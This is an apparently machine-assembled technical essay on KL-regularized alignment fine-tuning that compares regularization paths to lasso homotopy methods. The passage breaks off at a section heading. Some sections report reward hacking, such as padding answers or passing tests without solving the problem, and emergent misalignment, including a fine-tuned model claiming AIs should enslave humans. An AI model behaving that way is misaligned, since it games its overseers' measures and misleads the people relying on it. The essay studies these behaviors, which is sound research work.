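# Studying Alignment Fine-Tuning Along the Whole Regularization Path

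## KL-regularized fine-tuning and the family of models it defines

Alignment fine-tuning adjusts an already capable language model so that people judge its responses to be more helpful, honest or harmless. Developers usually first pretrain the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions by imitating selected examples. The best-known form of alignment fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from the resulting model and rewards it for the kinds of responses that human raters prefer.

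Most RLHF training penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. The weight on that penalty is a single number that developers normally set once, before training. Different weights give different models, so varying the weight defines a continuous family of models. Developers usually train one member of this family and leave the rest unexamined.

### Rewards and their proxies

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before alignment fine-tuning, and training measures distance from it. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, but developers sometimes start from a checkpoint of an earlier reinforcement learning run, as Lambert (2026) notes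 in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The reward comes from comparisons. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score the chosen response higher. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so a raw score has no absolute meaning. The reward model is also extrapolating when it scores a response unlike any the raters compared.

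The reward model's score is therefore a *proxy reward*, which training optimizes in place of a better measure of quality, the *gold reward*. In ordinary training nobody observes the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. "Gold" in such experiments means the output of a larger network, not human judgment, but researchers can measure it at every point. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

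### Measuring distance in nats

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Fine-tuning shifts the split to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence from the reference is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is 0.368 nats. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum possible with this reference.

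The KL penalty is largest where the new model puts substantial probability on a response that the reference policy almost never produced. If the reference policy had produced A only 1% of the time, raising A to 50% would give a KL divergence of 1.61 nats.

The order of the two policies matters as well. Swapping the 50/50 and 90/10 policies gives a divergence of 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, even though practitioners talk about "KL distance". RLHF normally puts the new model first, which Lambert calls the reverse KL. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the current model and averages the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to them.

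### The objective and its one free number

Putting reward and distance together gives the objective of KL-regularized fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here r is the proxy reward and β is the *KL strength*. Zhao writes that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", which is almost literally true, since β is an amount of reward per nat of KL divergence. When β is large, even a small change has to gain a lot of reward to be worthwhile, so the model stays near the reference policy. A small β lets the model move far from the reference policy to wherever the reward model assigns high reward.

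The two-response example illustrates the trade-off if A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. We can compare three policies: the unchanged reference, the 90/10 split, and the policy that always gives A.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A (reference) | 0.5 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% A | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.16 | **0.53** | 0.81 |
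| 100% A | 1.0 | 0.693 | −0.39 | 0.31 | **0.83** |

Each of the three splits is best at one of the regularization strengths, even though the reward, the reference policy and the prompt stay the same. If any split is allowed, the best share of A rises smoothly from one half towards one as β falls, following a closed-form expression.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two common reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model within the range of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since training without it could collapse the model onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason makes β hard to choose, because the right strength depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, and developers seldom know that in advance.

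### Direct preference optimization

The standard way to pursue the objective is to subtract β times the log-probability ratio from each response's reward and to run a reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs consisting of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, with the loss

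$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bracket measures how much the model has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the odds under the reference policy. Multiplied by β, it does the job that the gap between two reward scores does in the Bradley–Terry model.

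Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the KL-regularized objective, and β carries over unchanged even though the loss has no visible penalty term. Suppose raters choose A over B in 80% of comparisons. The matching reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the loss is lowest when β times the bracket equals that gap. The model therefore has to shift the log-odds of A against B by 1.39 nats at β = 1 and by 13.9 nats at β = 0.1, so a smaller β again means a model further from the reference policy.

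### What can go wrong along the way

Two kinds of misbehavior matter most for the choice of β. *Reward hacking* is obtaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. In Zhao's example, raters often prefer detailed answers because the short ones omit important qualifications. A reward model may then learn to reward length itself, and a model trained hard against it will pad its answers. In coding tasks, reward hacking can mean passing the tests without solving the problem. Some authors, including Aouad and colleagues, use "reward hacking" as another name for overoptimization. The distinction is useful here because an evaluator can look for and count instances of reward hacking in individual responses, whereas overoptimization is a relation between two average scores.

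*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned responses asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

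If a developer trains a model at one KL strength, say β = 0.1, and tests it for behaviors like these, the results describe only that model. A behavior present at 0.1 may be absent at 0.05, or the reverse. A behavior may also appear only at intermediate strengths, and be absent both near the reference policy and where the penalty is weak. Testing a single model cannot distinguish these cases or show how close the chosen β is to a point where the behavior changes. Whether tracing the whole family would show at which strengths undesirable behaviors appear and disappear depends partly on how one defines "the whole family".

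### Path, budget and trajectory

The *regularization path* is the set of optimal solutions obtained as β runs through all its values. When any distribution over responses is allowed, as in the two-response example, it is the *ideal path*, which neural networks may not match. In practice, researchers produce a *trained sweep*, a finite set of models trained at different KL strengths with everything else held fixed. Sweeps are usually coarse. In the UK AI Security Institute study *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained each of four open-weight models at three KL strengths, β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

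A *KL budget* caps the divergence instead of penalizing it. Aouad and colleagues maximize the expected proxy reward subject to an average KL divergence of at most K nats. If both problems are solved exactly, they give the same policies. Suppose the optimal policy for the penalized objective at some β has divergence K. Any policy within K nats that had a higher expected reward would also score higher on the penalized objective, so the first policy could not have been optimal.

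Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so β = 0.1 under one reward model is not comparable with β = 0.1 under another. A KL budget in nats does not depend on the reward scale, but equal KL distances need not mean equal amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They also cautioned that a small, targeted change could substantially alter behavior within a small KL budget. A low KL is therefore weak evidence that a particular behavior is absent.

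The *training trajectory* is the sequence of checkpoints within one run. It is the easiest of these objects to mistake for the path, because a run begins at the reference policy and, in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, its checkpoints move steadily further away. But β is constant throughout a run. An early checkpoint at β = 0.01 is an unfinished attempt at the optimum for 0.01, and it need not resemble the finished model for any larger β. Its behavior depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and what the model learned first. This is also true of DPO. Lambert describes its KL divergence as static, because β fixes the solution that training steps towards, but a DPO run that stops early has not reached that solution.

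Some evidence suggests that the difference between penalizing KL and stopping early may not matter much. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point, and the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. If that held generally, the checkpoints of one unpenalized run could replace a compute-intensive sweep over penalty strengths. But it seems unwise to rely on this when studying behaviors. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their penalized runs also reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, so policies with equal KL were not identical. The result also describes an average score, which could stay level while a rare behavior appeared or disappeared.

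Published curves of misbehavior often plot it against training steps rather than the strength of the KL penalty. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints every 10 steps while fine-tuning an open-weight coding model. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code on measures of misalignment. This result shows when the divergence began during training, but not how strong a KL penalty would have prevented it. Golechha and colleagues plotted reward hacking over training steps separately for each β, which distinguishes training time from penalty strength.

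### Notation, and entry and exit points

Here β always means KL strength, although Aouad and colleagues use it for noise in preference labels, and Gao and colleagues use it for a coefficient in a fitted curve. The *inverse strength*, t = 1/β, is often more convenient because it is 0 at the reference policy and grows as the penalty weakens. We use λ only for the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, although Lambert's chapter on regularization uses it for the KL weight. The *mixing weight*, w, adjusts a model trained at strength β to an approximate strength of β/w when it generates text.

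The *behavior rate* is the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that show a given behavior. To locate a behavior on the path, an evaluator picks a level, say 1%, and tracks the rate from the reference policy onward as t rises and β falls. An *entry point* is a KL strength at which the rate rises above the level, and an *exit point* is a KL strength at which it falls below. A behavior may have several of each, or none. If the reference policy already shows the behavior at a rate above 1%, there is no initial entry point, and the first crossing, if there is one, is an exit point.

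These points depend on the measurement as well as the model. A level of 5% would move them, and so might a different set of prompts or a stricter judge of what counts as the behavior. A sweep of trained models can only place each point within a range of β. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate is 0.2% in the reference policy, 3% at β = 0.1 and 0.5% at β = 0.02. Then there is an entry point above 0.1 and an exit point between 0.1 and 0.02. Either range could also contain a second band that the sweep missed.

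## How statisticians compute a whole solution path

Statisticians who fit penalized regressions must choose a penalty strength from a continuous range. For some of these regressions, they found that solving for every strength in the range takes little more computation than solving for one. The standard example is the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to exactly zero. Along its regularization path, variables enter or leave the model at specific penalty strengths.

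### The lasso and its optimality conditions

Linear regression predicts a response from a weighted sum of predictors. The main example in *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) is a study of 442 diabetes patients, in which ten baseline measurements, including age, body mass index and blood pressure, serve to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error, and it normally gives every predictor a non-zero coefficient. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values:

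$$\min_{b}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|y - Xb\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |b_j| .$$

Here y contains the responses, each column x_j of X is one predictor, and b contains the coefficients. Analysts usually center the predictors and scale them to unit length, so that the penalty applies to them on the same scale. The model with all coefficients at zero corresponds to the reference policy in fine-tuning. A large λ keeps the solution at zero, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

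Let c_j be the product of x_j with the residual y − Xb, which is proportional to the correlation between predictor j and whatever the model has not yet explained. Moving b_j away from zero by a small amount δ, in the direction of c_j, reduces the squared-error term by about |c_j|δ and adds λδ to the penalty. The move pays only if |c_j| is greater than λ. The optimality conditions, as Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, state them, follow the same logic:

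$$c_j = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(b_j)\;\text{ if } b_j \neq 0, \qquad |c_j| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } b_j = 0 .$$

Every predictor in the model therefore has the same absolute correlation with the residual, and no predictor outside the model has a higher one. The solution is unique if the predictors whose absolute correlations equal λ are linearly independent.

The exact zeros come from the kink in the absolute value at zero. Moving a coefficient away from zero immediately adds λ per unit to the penalty, so a weak predictor's coefficient stays at zero over a range of λ. *Ridge regression* penalizes squared coefficients instead. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so a small first step adds almost nothing to it, and ridge coefficients are generally non-zero at every finite penalty strength.

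### From one event to the next

Suppose we know which predictors are in the model at some λ, a group called the *active set* S, and whether each coefficient is positive or negative, recorded in a vector s of +1s and −1s. The optimality conditions then reduce to a set of linear equations with the solution

$$b_S(\lambda) = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\,(X_S^\top y - \lambda s),$$

and all other coefficients are zero. Since λ appears only once, multiplying a fixed vector, each coefficient moves along a straight line for as long as S and s stay the same. The path is a chain of straight segments, and computing it means finding the joints. The *homotopy algorithm* does this in four steps:

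1. Start at the largest absolute value of x_j^⊤y. At this λ and above it, all coefficients are zero. The predictor that attains the maximum is the first member of S.
2. Use the formula to find the direction in which the coefficients move as λ falls.
3. For each predictor outside S, find the λ at which its correlation with the residual would equal λ in absolute value. For each predictor in S, find the λ at which its coefficient would reach zero. The first of these values that λ meets on its way down is the next event.
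4. Jump to that λ, add the new predictor to S or remove the one whose coefficient has reached zero, and return to step 2. Stop at λ = 0.

Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) explain in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* that each event has a closed-form location, so the algorithm can go straight from one joint to the next without searching over λ. Markowitz found the same piecewise linear structure in 1952 while studying investment portfolios, and Osborne, Presnell and Turlach developed the homotopy method for the lasso in 2000.

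Efron and colleagues derived nearly the same procedure from geometry. *Least angle regression* (LARS) begins with the predictor most correlated with the response and raises its coefficient until a second predictor is equally correlated with the residual. It then moves in the direction that makes equal angles with both until a third predictor is equally correlated, and so on. Plain LARS never drops a predictor and takes as many steps as there are predictors. It produces the lasso path with one extra rule, which is to remove a predictor when its coefficient reaches zero and recompute the direction.

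In the diabetes study, the extra rule applied only once. With all ten variables in the model, the coefficient of variable 7, a blood serum measurement, reached zero and the variable left. It returned one step later, so the lasso took 12 steps, compared with 10 for LARS. With 64 predictors built from the same data, the lasso took 103 steps and LARS took 64. Even so, computing a LARS-style path takes the same order of computation as one least-squares fit on all the predictors, according to *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007).

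### Two worked examples

For example, three orthonormal predictors, which have unit length and are uncorrelated with one another, might have least-squares coefficients of 3, −1.5 and 0.5. Because the predictors are orthonormal, X^⊤X is the identity matrix and the formula treats each predictor separately. Each lasso coefficient is the least-squares coefficient moved towards zero by λ, or zero if λ is larger than that coefficient's absolute value.

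| λ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The predictors enter at λ = 3, 1.5 and 0.5, in order of the size of their coefficients, and none leaves. If all paths looked like this, we could infer a good deal about the rest of the family from a single model, because any predictor present at λ = 1 would also be present at every smaller λ.

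Correlated predictors can break this pattern. Suppose predictors 1 and 2 are uncorrelated with each other, predictor 3 has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them, and the least-squares coefficients are 1, 1 and −0.1. Predictor 3 hardly matters in the full model, but it enters first, at λ = 1.3, because its product with the response is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, compared with 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 for predictors 1 and 2.

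As λ falls, b₃ grows as 1.3 − λ. The correlation of predictors 1 and 2 with the residual is 0.93 − 0.7(1.3 − λ), or 0.02 + 0.7λ, which stays below λ until λ = 0.067. Predictors 1 and 2 then enter together, when b₃ has reached 1.23. The formula for three active predictors now gives b₁ = b₂ = 1 − 15λ and b₃ = 20λ − 0.1, so b₃ shrinks as the penalty is relaxed further and reaches zero at λ = 0.005.

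| λ | b₁ and b₂ | b₃ | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | Predictor 3 enters |
| 0.067 | 0 | 1.23 | Predictors 1 and 2 enter |
| 0.005 | 0.925 | 0 | Predictor 3 leaves |
| 0.0008 | 0.929 | 0 | Predictor 3 returns, now negative |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | Least-squares solution |

Predictor 3 and the response are both almost proportional to the sum of predictors 1 and 2, so predictor 3 alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the response. While the penalty is strong, the model uses predictor 3 as a stand-in for the other two, because one coefficient of about 1.2 incurs a smaller penalty than two coefficients of nearly 1. Once the penalty is weak enough for the model to use predictors 1 and 2, little variation is left for predictor 3 to explain.

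An analyst who fitted this model only at λ = 0.1 would find just predictor 3, while fitting it only at λ = 0.003 would give predictors 1 and 2 without predictor 3. The analyst could not infer either result from the other. The example shows that three correlated variables and a convex objective are enough to produce an effect that appears only in a band of intermediate strengths. It does not show that misbehavior in language models follows the same pattern.

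The second example also violates the standard algorithm's assumption that only one variable enters or leaves at a time. In *The Homotopy Method Revisited*, Bringmann, Cremers and colleagues (2018) show that the usual step can fail at such ties because it may move a newly added coefficient in a direction that violates the optimality conditions. Their generalized method solves a small constrained least-squares problem at each joint and always completes the path. In this example, the usual step still works because both new coefficients move in the permitted direction. Efron and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for ties, adding a little random noise to the responses to break them.

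### Straight paths and curved ones

Rosset and Zhu (2007), in *Piecewise Linear Regularized Solution Paths*, asked which other problems have paths made of straight segments. For a loss L and a penalty J, both twice differentiable near the solution, the path moves at the rate

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial \lambda} = -\left[\nabla^2 L(b) + \lambda\,\nabla^2 J(b)\right]^{-1}\nabla J(b).$$

The path is straight where this direction stays constant. A piecewise quadratic loss and a piecewise linear penalty are sufficient for this, because on each piece ∇²L and ∇J are then constant and ∇²J is zero. The lasso meets this condition, and so does a version of it that Rosset and Zhu proposed for data with outliers, in which the loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. The path for that version bends at entries and exits, and also whenever a data point's residual crosses from one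 part of the loss to the other. Ridge regression does not meet the condition. Its penalty is curved, so λ stays inside the inverse and the path is generally curved.

Support vector machines, which separate two classes of points by as wide a margin as possible, reverse the roles of loss and penalty. Their penalty is quadratic and their usual loss is piecewise linear. If the adjustable weight multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, the problem has the form that Rosset and Zhu require, and the solution moves in straight segments as that weight changes. Where two segments meet, training points enter or leave the set of *support vectors*, the points that determine the boundary.

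Many useful problems, including logistic regression with a lasso penalty, have curved paths. One approach predicts the next solution from the current direction, then corrects it with an ordinary optimizer. *A Generic Path Algorithm for Regularized Statistical Estimation* (Zhou and Wu, 2018) instead treats the path as the solution of a differential equation that describes how the coefficients move as the penalty changes. A numerical solver follows this equation until a coefficient or constraint becomes active or inactive, then restarts with the equation for the new active set. In the paper's example of predicting which of 1,371 US companies become leveraged buyout targets, computing the whole path took seconds on a laptop.

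Zhou and Wu also explain that following a path makes sense only if the solution is unique and moves continuously as the penalty changes. A strictly convex objective guarantees uniqueness, and continuity follows if the objective also rises without limit far from its minimum. If the loss is convex but not strictly so, as in least squares with more predictors than observations, the path may be well defined only for larger penalties.

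### How many segments a path can have

The homotopy algorithm is efficient only if the path doesn't have too many segments. In practice, the number of segments tends to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Mairal and Yu proved that in the worst case it is exactly (3^p + 1)/2 for p predictors. Each coefficient can be positive, negative or zero, which gives 3^p possible sign patterns. No pattern can occupy two separate segments, and a non-zero pattern and its opposite cannot both appear, which leaves (3^p + 1)/2. To show that a path can reach this limit, they designed a new predictor that enters late and forces the existing coefficients back through zero to the opposite signs. Adding it turns a path with k segments into one with 3k − 1, so eleven predictors built this way produce 88,574 segments.

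Gärtner, Jaggi and Maria (2009), in *An Exponential Lower Bound on the Complexity of Regularization Paths*, had already found the same exponential growth in the number of bends for support vector machines, contradicting a widely repeated conjecture that the number grows only linearly. A better algorithm would not help in such cases, because just writing down the exact path takes exponential time.

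Approximate paths avoid the problem. Mairal and Yu measure error by the relative duality gap, a computable upper limit on how far a solution's objective exceeds the optimum, as a share of the objective. For a tolerance ε, they show that about ln(λ_max/λ_min)/√ε segments are enough to cover the range from λ_max down to λ_min, however many predictors there are. A tolerance of 1% and a thousandfold range of λ need at most 70 segments. Their experiments bear this out:

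| Dataset | Predictors | Segments, exact path | Segments, 1% tolerance | Segments, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon | 500 | 517 | 61 | 22 |
| PCMAC | 3,289 | 2,561 | 53 | 18 |
| Worst-case construction | 11 | 88,574 | 146 | 51 |

This is encouraging for anyone who can run only a few fits, but the guarantee covers the value of the objective, not which predictors the model includes. In the second worked example, the exact solution at λ = 0.003 excludes predictor 3. The solution for λ = 0.006 still includes it, with a coefficient of 0.02, yet using that solution at λ = 0.003 worsens the objective by only about 0.5%. A path can therefore stay within 1% of the optimal objective everywhere and still be off by a factor of two in the λ at which a predictor exits, so locating events takes a finer tolerance than finding a good model.

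### Grids and warm starts

Exact path-following is now less common in everyday use. *A Survey of Numerical Algorithms that can Solve the Lasso Problems* (2023) attributes the declining popularity of LARS to its limited computational efficiency. Statisticians now usually fit the model over a grid of penalty strengths with *warm starts*, using the solution at each strength as the optimizer's starting point for the next. Neighboring solutions are usually close together, so each fit after the first needs little computation. In a convex problem with a unique solution, a fit run to convergence reaches the same answer from any starting point, so the choice affects only the speed.

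A common recipe, which *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) takes from Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, uses 100 values of λ equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, from the smallest λ at which all coefficients are zero down to a thousandth of it. In the second worked example, this grid would start at 1.3, shrink λ by about 7% at each step and end at 0.0013. It would locate the exit at 0.005 to within one step, but it would stop before predictor 3 returns at 0.0008. The recipe is a convention, and *Continuation Path with Linear Convergence Rate* (2021) notes that the field still lacked a principled way to choose the grid and the accuracy of each fit.

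### Stopping early instead of penalizing

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping the run early, and there is a similar, older result in regression. Gradient descent on the unpenalized squared error, started from zero, fits the strongest patterns in the data first. Stopping it early keeps the coefficients small, much as a ridge penalty does. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) made this comparison precise for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, by matching a stopping time of 1/λ to a ridge penalty of λ. Training time therefore plays the same role as the inverse of the KL penalty's strength.

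Ridge and gradient flow each keep a share of the least-squares fit in every direction of the data. In a direction with variance v, ridge keeps v/(v + λ) and gradient flow keeps 1 − e^(−v/λ). When v is a tenth of λ, the shares are 9% and 10%. When v equals λ, they are 50% and 63%, and when v is ten times λ, they are 91% and more than 99.9%. No other way of matching times to penalties makes the two methods agree in every direction. Even so, Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge at the matched penalty. When both methods are tuned optimally, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

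Ali and colleagues also showed that each stopped solution is the exact optimum of a penalized problem, but the penalty is heavier on low-variance directions than ridge's. So in least squares the training trajectory is a regularization path for a different penalty. The difference has little effect on average error but can have a large effect on events such as sign changes. In the second worked example, the ridge coefficient of predictor 3 changes from positive to negative at λ = 0.0015, while under gradient flow it changes sign at a time that corresponds to λ = 0.005. Using the trajectory to locate the ridge sign change would therefore overestimate λ by a factor of more than three.

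The agreement is closer for KL divergence in one special case. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that early stopping and an explicit KL penalty produce identical paths when the loss is linear and the training method is exponentiated gradient descent. This method updates a probability distribution by multiplying each probability by a positive factor and rescaling, and its natural measure of distance is the KL divergence. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so T steps of size η amount to a single step of size ηT, and that step solves the KL-penalized problem with weight 1/(ηT).

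Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so an idealized run that adjusted those probabilities directly, with exact gradients, would follow the ideal path itself. This may partly explain why early stopping resembled a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Real fine-tuning adjusts network weights, each of which affects the probabilities of many responses, so its path need not match the ideal one. For general convex losses, Paik and colleagues' guarantees for the KL case also weaken as the number of possible outcomes grows, although in their experiments the stopped and penalized paths stayed close.

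### What carries over to a KL penalty

The efficient methods for the lasso depend on convexity, a unique solution and exact zeros. The KL-regularized objective also has the first two properties, as long as the policy can be any distribution over responses. The expected reward is linear in the policy and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so each β has one optimal policy, which changes continuously with β.

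The lasso's exact zeros do not carry over to fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The lasso penalty rises by λ for each unit a coefficient moves away from zero, which keeps weak predictors out. The KL penalty instead falls as a response's probability rises from zero, and the rate of this fall per unit of probability grows without limit near zero. Any response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some probability at every positive β, however low its reward. Each behavior's rate follows a smooth curve that crosses whatever level the evaluator has picked, with no point where it first leaves zero, so a homotopy algorithm has no sequence of breakpoints to jump between.

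The training losses of neural networks are also nonconvex. They have many local minima and saddle points, as *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) notes, so an optimizer at a given β may settle on any of several solutions. Varying the penalty weight may also miss part of the family. *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (2023) states that minimizing a weighted sum of two objectives recovers every optimal trade-off only when both are convex. If the curve of best achievable reward against KL had a dent, no value of β would select the models there, and the optimum would jump from one side of the dent to the other as β fell. A KL budget could still reach those models, so the penalty and the budget would no longer produce the same family.

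Warm starts also become less dependable, because the starting point can now change the answer. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (2023) traced paths for small networks that select their input variables. When the computation started from a sparse network and relaxed the penalty, the network added no further variables until it added all the rest at once. Starting from the full network and tightening the penalty gave a smooth path. An entry point found in the first direction would therefore have depended as much on the order of the computation as on the penalty, and a warm-started sweep of language models could have the same problem.

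## How the ideal model changes as KL strength falls

One formula gives the optimal policy at every KL strength β, so the ideal path has no local optima and does not depend on the order of the sweep. Those problems arise when a neural network has to approximate the optimal policy. The formula also shows how fast any behavior becomes more or less common as β falls, and which behaviors must eventually disappear.

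### The optimal policy at each strength

With t = 1/β, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)} .$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by Z_t(x) makes the results sum to 1. At t = 0 every factor is 1, so the ideal model is the reference policy. The arbitrary constant in a prompt's rewards cancels between numerator and denominator.

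The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π_t/π_ref) + β log Z_t. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z_t \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) .$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_t, so π_t is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which gives this proof, calls the last term the *regret* of π, the amount by which π falls short of the best possible objective. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum at β = 1 gives response A 73% of the time and scores 0.62. The 90/10 split scored 0.53, and the 0.09 difference equals its KL divergence from the optimum in nats.

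The formula is much older than language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets it as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential factor as the weight of the evidence. The reference policy and the optimum at one KL strength also determine the optimum at every other strength. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

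### The path equations

Suppose we raise t slightly. The derivative of log Z_t is the current average reward, E_t[r], so the log-probability of each response changes at the rate r(y) − E_t[r]. Responses that score above the model's current average gain probability and those below it lose probability. For any quantity f that we can measure on a response, such as its length, summing over responses gives

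$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, r),$$

where the subscript means that responses come from π_t. Three special cases matter most:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Var}_t(r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\, p_B = p_B\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[r \mid B] - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big).$$

Here p_B is the rate of behavior B, and E_t[r | B] is the average reward of the responses that show it. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the covariance rule for the probability of a set of hard cases. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the rule for KL, which follows from writing the divergence as t·E_t[r] − log Z_t. These equations hold for a single prompt. For a set of prompts, each rate of change is the average of the individual prompts' rates of change.

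Since a variance is never negative, both proxy reward and KL can only rise as β falls. Dividing one rate by the other shows that reward rises by exactly β per extra nat of KL. This gain per nat shrinks as β falls, so the curve of reward against KL is concave, and every model on it can be reached with some penalty weight. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that sweeping t traces the best reward achievable at each KL, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that every KL budget has a matching penalty weight.

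The equation for p_B explains much of how behaviors enter and exit. A behavior B becomes more common while its average reward exceeds the model's average reward, and less common once it falls below. If all the responses that show B on a given prompt earn the same reward, the model's average can overtake B's reward at most once, because that average only rises. B's rate therefore has a single peak, with two exceptions. It never falls if B earns the highest possible reward, and it never rises if B scores below average in the reference policy.

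### A worked example with three kinds of answer

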